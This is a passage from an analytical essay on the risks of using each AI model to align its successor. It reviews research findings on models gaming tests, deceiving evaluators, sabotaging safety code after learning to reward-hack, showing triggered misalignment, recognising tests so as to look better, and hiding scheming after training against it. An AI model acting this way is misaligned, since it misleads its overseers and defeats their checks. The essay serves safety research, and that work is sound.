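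In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025), Joshua Clymer applies the idea to safety research. He imagines an AI that faithfully simulates a researcher working for three months. This AI builds one that simulates six months of work, which builds one that simulates 12 months, and so on. After 12 doublings, the simulated work would span about 1,000 years. Critics replied that several people with three months each often can't do what one person can do in six, and that a group of safe parts is not necessarily safe. Clymer answered that he chose the scheme because it is easy to discuss, and that he expects AI agents to eventually find much more efficient ones.

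Clymer's claim is also relative. He argues that if AI agents are at least as capable and trustworthy as the people they replace, handing research over to them is safer than keeping people in charge, but he does not try to show that it is safe.

The most recent version of the argument is in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) by Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic. Leike argues that people need only build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align a superintelligence directly. He expects such a model to come from a series of modest improvements to existing ones, so that safeguards can improve at the same pace. In the debate *Will we get alignment by default*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso goes further, arguing that some current models are already good "to their core" and that each generation could help align the next, all the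 way to superintelligence. His opponent thinks that current methods are too weak for this and that there may be only one chance.

*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to the whole plan. It argues that companies that intend to use AI to align stronger AI have admitted they can't solve the problem themselves, and are relying on a technique nobody has ever used. That is a good reason to ask for strong evidence at every step, but not much reason to think the steps will fail, since developers can try them first on models too weak to do great harm.

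### Whether errors add up or correct themselves

In the ten-step example of bio-creep, small losses accumulated because nothing pushed performance back up. Clymer thinks alignment may behave more like a ball in a bowl. A nudge moves the ball, but it rolls back unless the nudge is strong enough to push it over the edge.

Suppose each new model adds 2 units of drift away from the intended behaviour. Without correction, the drift after ten models is 20 units. If each generation also removes half of the drift it inherits, the total after *n* models is 4(1 − 0.5<sup>*n*</sup>), which never exceeds 4. In general, the limit is the drift added at each step divided by the share removed. If each generation removes only a tenth, the limit is 20 units, the same as the uncorrected drift after ten models, but the total takes many more than ten models to get close to it.

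How much of the drift gets corrected therefore matters a great deal, and nobody knows the answer. Clymer suggests using a varied population of AI agents that would fail in different ways and notice one another's faults, but he does not know whether the bowl describes real models well. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the supposed basin as an abstract way of talking about ordinary engineering, in which people test a design, understand what went wrong and fix it. On that description, the pull towards the centre is limited by how well the engineers can find and understand the faults.

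A correction may also hide a fault without fixing it. One critic of Clymer's post argued that if developers detect a model scheming and train it to stop, they may mainly teach it to scheme less visibly. Clymer proposed using one detection method to check whether training against another had worked. This might help, but only if the two methods don't fail in the same cases.

Small risks add up over a long series of steps. If each of Clymer's twelve doublings had an independent 1% chance of permanently losing alignment, the chance of losing it at some point would be about 11%. A model could also behave well until it was put in charge of building its successor and then defect. Clymer regards detecting or preventing such a plan as the main problem left for humans.

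### Is there an aligned model to start from?

The evidence for a starting case improved during 2025. Leike lists models from early that year that gamed their tests, lied, or often deceived people in evaluations. Anthropic then measured successive models with automated audits like the one it ran on Opus 4.1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Opus 4, which was four months older, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

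Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* disputes the starting case. It argues that current models tend to pursue the appearance of success at a task, because training rewarded a jumble of motives that produce this appearance. It does not claim that they deliberately sabotage work or have a coherent hidden goal. Even so, this would be a bad trait in a model that helps to build its successor. An assistant that makes unfinished work look finished wastes a user's time, but a model with the same habit might report that its successor is aligned because that would make the project look successful.

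According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), more capable models have so far also been better aligned, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but each failure does three times the harm, the expected harm per task rises by 50%, even though the new model looks better on failure rate alone.

Even with a good starting case, the step depends on four premises:

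- A small change in training produces a small change in behaviour.
- The old model's hidden defects do not pass to the new one.
- The old model's good record is evidence about the new one.
- The tests that compare the two models measure what matters.

### When a small change in training has large effects

Emergent misalignment is the best-known counterexample to the idea that small changes have small effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks. In each example, the assistant wrote code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples was about ethics, politics or AI.

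The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%.

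Two further experiments are particularly hard to reconcile with the stepwise argument. In one, the assistant's answers in the training data contained the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, and the misalignment did not appear. A developer comparing the two training sets would probably have called the differences minor, yet only the original set produced a broadly misaligned model. In the second experiment, researchers trained models to write flawed code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. These models gave misaligned answers about half the time when the phrase was present and less than 0.1% of the time when it was not, so testers who did not know the phrase would have found almost no misalignment.

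Later work has produced similar misalignment without insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about sports. The method worked even on very small models. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that a model that learned to cheat on Anthropic's own coding exercises also began to sabotage code meant for safety research, in 12% of trials. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, most of the wider misbehaviour did not develop.

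The effect of the training examples seems to depend on what they imply about the kind of assistant that would give such answers. Examples in which the assistant secretly harms a user suggest a malicious character, while examples in which it fulfills a harmless request do not. This explanation fits the results fairly well, but developers cannot yet use it to predict which update will cause problems.

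Small changes in training can also make a model better aligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) restored good behaviour in misaligned models with a few hundred harmless examples. Leike reports that simple changes to training data are very effective at improving alignment, and that it would be fairly easy to make an evil version of Claude that was just as capable. The size of a change in training is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve or worsen a model's alignment.

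Most updates are still uneventful, as Opus 4.1 was, and the experiments used data that was bad in some way. But developers can include bad data by accident, and OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o came from changes that had each looked beneficial. The premise holds often enough to help with planning tests, but it isn't reliable enough to replace them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

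Developers often train new models partly on the output of older ones, after removing anything that looks harmful. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) tested whether this filtering is enough. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that were simply lists of numbers, and used them to train a "student" that had started as a copy of the same underlying model. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

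Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and the researchers also removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different underlying models. It also did not appear when the researchers put the lists of numbers in the student's prompt instead of training the student on them. This suggests that the numbers carried traces of the teacher's parameters, the internal settings that training adjusts, rather than a hidden message that any reader could decode. Only a model with nearly the same parameters would pick up these traces.

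A short calculation shows why. Let *t* be the small change in parameters that turned the original model into the teacher. On a given input, it shifts the output by about *Jt*, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each parameter. Suppose the student starts from the same original model and takes one small training step to bring its output closer to the teacher's. If the training minimises squared error, the step is in the direction

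*s* = *J*<sup>T</sup>*Jt*

and the overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is *s* · *t* = |*Jt*|², which can't be negative. So imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student towards the teacher's parameters, or at worst leaves it no further away. The result holds only for small steps and a shared starting point, but many updates to an existing model meet roughly those conditions.

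This puts two of the premises in conflict. A successor that starts from the same underlying model is more likely to behave like its predecessor, as the stepwise argument requires, but also more likely to pick up hidden defects from the predecessor's output. A developer can avoid this by starting from a newly trained model, but the step from predecessor to successor is then larger.

A new product does not always inherit the faults of the earlier one. The surgical tape that descended from a recalled mesh did much better than its predicate, and an AI model can likewise lose its predecessor's fault in later training. But the developer has to test for the fault, because reading the training data will not reveal it.

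### How much an old record is worth

An old model's good record may not justify expecting at least as good a record from an improved one. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) found that this reasoning can mislead even when the new software is certain to be more reliable than the old.

If an improvement makes a fault rarer without removing it, tests are also less likely to find the fault. It is therefore a mistake to apply one's beliefs about the old system unchanged to the new one and then update them with the new one's test results, even though this looks cautious because the new system is at least as good.

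Suppose a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that the old model never sabotages a task, and a 10% chance that it sabotages one task in 100. The new model is certainly no worse. The developer tries it on 1,000 tasks and sees no sabotage.

If the developer applies the old beliefs unchanged, 1,000 tasks without an incident lower the estimated rate of sabotage to about one task in 21 million. A model that sabotaged one task in 100 would have only a 0.004% chance of getting through that many tasks without an incident, so the developer can practically rule out such a model.

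But suppose that, if the old model had the fault, the new one still has it at a tenth of the rate, or one task in 1,000. It would then have a 37% chance of passing the same test. The chance that the new model has the fault is now about 4%, and the estimated rate of sabotage is one task in 25,000, more than 800 times the earlier estimate. The developer has badly underestimated the risk, even though the new model is better than the old one in this case.

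According to Littlewood and colleagues, an assessor can still use old records, but has to consider the least favourable way in which the new system could be better. The assessor then has to subtract any doubt about whether it is better at all from the resulting confidence. If a developer is 99% confident that the old model met some standard and 95% confident that the new one is no worse, these figures together support only 94% confidence that the new one meets it.

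AI models also have little time to build up a record. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 eight weeks after Sonnet 4.5, by the dates Leike gives, whereas Downer's case for old aircraft designs rests on decades of flights. But a popular model gets a lot of use in that time. At 10 million conversations a day, it would have 560 million in eight weeks, and if none went wrong, one could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about one in 190 million conversations.

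However, nobody would know whether any of the conversations had gone wrong. Unlike a plane crash, subtly sabotaged research is easy to miss because it looks much like an honest mistake. Eight weeks of conversations also contain little evidence about work that only the new model can do, or about faults that take months to matter.

### Tests that the model recognises

Comparing a new AI model with an earlier one requires reliable tests, but models can often tell when someone is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing.

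Test recognition would matter less if its rate stayed the same from one model to the next, because it would affect both models in a comparison equally. Suppose two models each misbehave in 10% of real situations but never when they recognise a test. If the old model recognises 20% of tests and the new one recognises 60%, the old model will misbehave in 8% of tests and the new one in 4%. The new model will appear to misbehave half as often, although the two misbehave equally often in real use.

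Some evidence suggests that this is not the main reason for the recent improvement. Leike reports that Anthropic found a set of training data that was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests. After the company removed the data, the model recognised tests less often and was also less misaligned. His best guess is that test recognition has had some effect, but a fairly minor one compared with the real progress. He limits this estimate to Anthropic's models, and the company could make it only by looking inside them, which an outside evaluator with ordinary access could not do.

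Tests can also be too unlike the work that follows. One critic of Clymer's post gives the example of a kind and well-behaved musician who is put in charge of a country's economy. The musician could make terrible decisions even if the kindness was real, because good judgement about economic policy is a separate skill that nobody had tested. Clymer replied that developers would have to show separately that AI agents are as skilled as top human experts. That is a sensible requirement, but it means developers need direct evidence about the new model for each new kind of work, which its resemblance to the old model can't provide.

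The tests are weaker still if the predecessor helps to run them. According to Leike, by January 2026 Claude was running automated audits at Anthropic and reading most of the transcripts. This makes sense because people could never read so many. But one reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that closely related models would tend to make the same ones.

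If two auditors each miss 10% of serious faults and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of the faults would get past both, but almost 10% could if the second auditor is nearly a copy of the first. When an auditor is also the predecessor of the model it examines, the faults it overlooks may be the ones the two share. Using models from other companies as auditors and having people check a random sample would reduce this problem.

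### Where comparing AI models is easier, and where it is harder

AI developers have a large advantage over makers of aircraft and implants because they can keep an exact copy of every earlier model and run it beside the new one on the same tests as often as they like. If the old model misbehaves in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and the new one in 2 of every 1,000, a developer would need about 23,500 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. That many conversations is feasible, but a hip implant trial with as many patients would be enormous.

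Copies of earlier models also remain available for comparison, whereas a drug or device can go off the market. A developer could compare each new model with its immediate predecessor, the best earlier one and the first in the series. If something goes wrong after release, the developer can usually go back to the previous version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

The main disadvantage is that nobody designs a model's behaviour part by part. Under the changed product rule, an aircraft maker can identify the areas that a change affects and keep the old evidence for the rest. Further training of a model, however, can alter parameters involved in almost everything it does. In the insecure-code experiments, training on a programming task also changed models' opinions about whether humans should be free. No part of a model's behaviour is clearly separate from the change, so a developer has no good basis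 for exempting any of it from new tests.

Developers can't safely assume that most of a new model is unchanged from the previous one, but they can test far more of it than an aircraft maker could test of an aircraft. The similarity of two models is therefore most useful for deciding what to test first and for interpreting the results.

### Is safety engineering the right model?

Regulators and developers increasingly want such arguments set out in a safety case, and OpenAI now requires this. The nuclear, aviation and defence industries already use safety cases. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that a safety case has to show that the risk is acceptable, not just that the developer followed good procedures.

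Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has warned against taking safety engineering as the main model for AI. Safety engineers mostly deal with very complicated systems made of parts they understand, and their main difficulty is managing that complexity. An AI system may be a fairly simple arrangement around a model that nobody understands, and the danger comes from an adversary, which may be a user or the model itself. An AI model might behave better while it is being tested, but a metal hip does not wear more slowly during a test, so only people could mislead the reviewers in the aircraft and device cases.

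Some people who replied to Shlegeris thought he had conceded too much. One argued that our inability to rule out hostile AI systems is a temporary gap in knowledge, which alignment research exists to close. Shlegeris accepted that a safety case could in theory avoid treating the model as an adversary. Another argued that requiring companies to show that risks are acceptable would encourage safety research even if the analogy is imperfect. This is probably right about incentives, but it does not strengthen a weak argument from similarity.

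Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) argue the opposite in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. They want AI safety arguments to build on established practice, including the search for hazards in the setting where people will use a system. An unchanged model can become more dangerous when a hospital starts to rely on it for treatment decisions, and comparing two models in isolation would miss this. They acknowledge that safety cases have little robust evidence behind them and that a company can reduce one to paperwork.

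Both sides are partly right, and they largely address different problems. Established practice helps identify where a fault would do harm, but it is much less useful for finding out whether a model is hiding one. The stepwise argument depends most on answering that second question.

### Comparative arguments in AI safety cases

The stepwise argument already appears in the literature on safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and identifies nine that explicitly used comparative arguments, which infer that a system is safe because it is no worse than some baseline. One of its examples is an updated language model whose two predecessors were used safely for more than a year. The new version does at least as well on safety benchmarks, so the developer infers that it is safe too.

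Lee and colleagues treat this as a legitimate form of reasoning, but note that it can't guarantee future behaviour and that analogies weaken as systems diverge. They also found that comparative claims often named a baseline without saying whether anyone had established that it was safe, or how much worse the new system could be. The medical devices on sale in 1976 also became predicates without a record showing that they were safe. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release, so most had no way to detect that a baseline had become unsafe.

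Their remedy is to make each safety case state its baseline, its numerical limits, the quality of its evidence and the events that would require a new assessment. Buhl and colleagues sketch one such limit. A hypothetical developer assesses a model with a margin for expected improvements, including a year of better prompting and software tools, and must prepare a new safety case once improvements exceed that margin. Like Anthropic's old threshold of four times the effective compute, this limit applies to the combined effect of small improvements. But a margin for capabilities would not detect a change like the one Betley and colleagues produced, because their model became misaligned without becoming more capable. A safety case for alignment would need to repeat its behavioural tests after every round of training, even when the new model's abilities were well within the margin.
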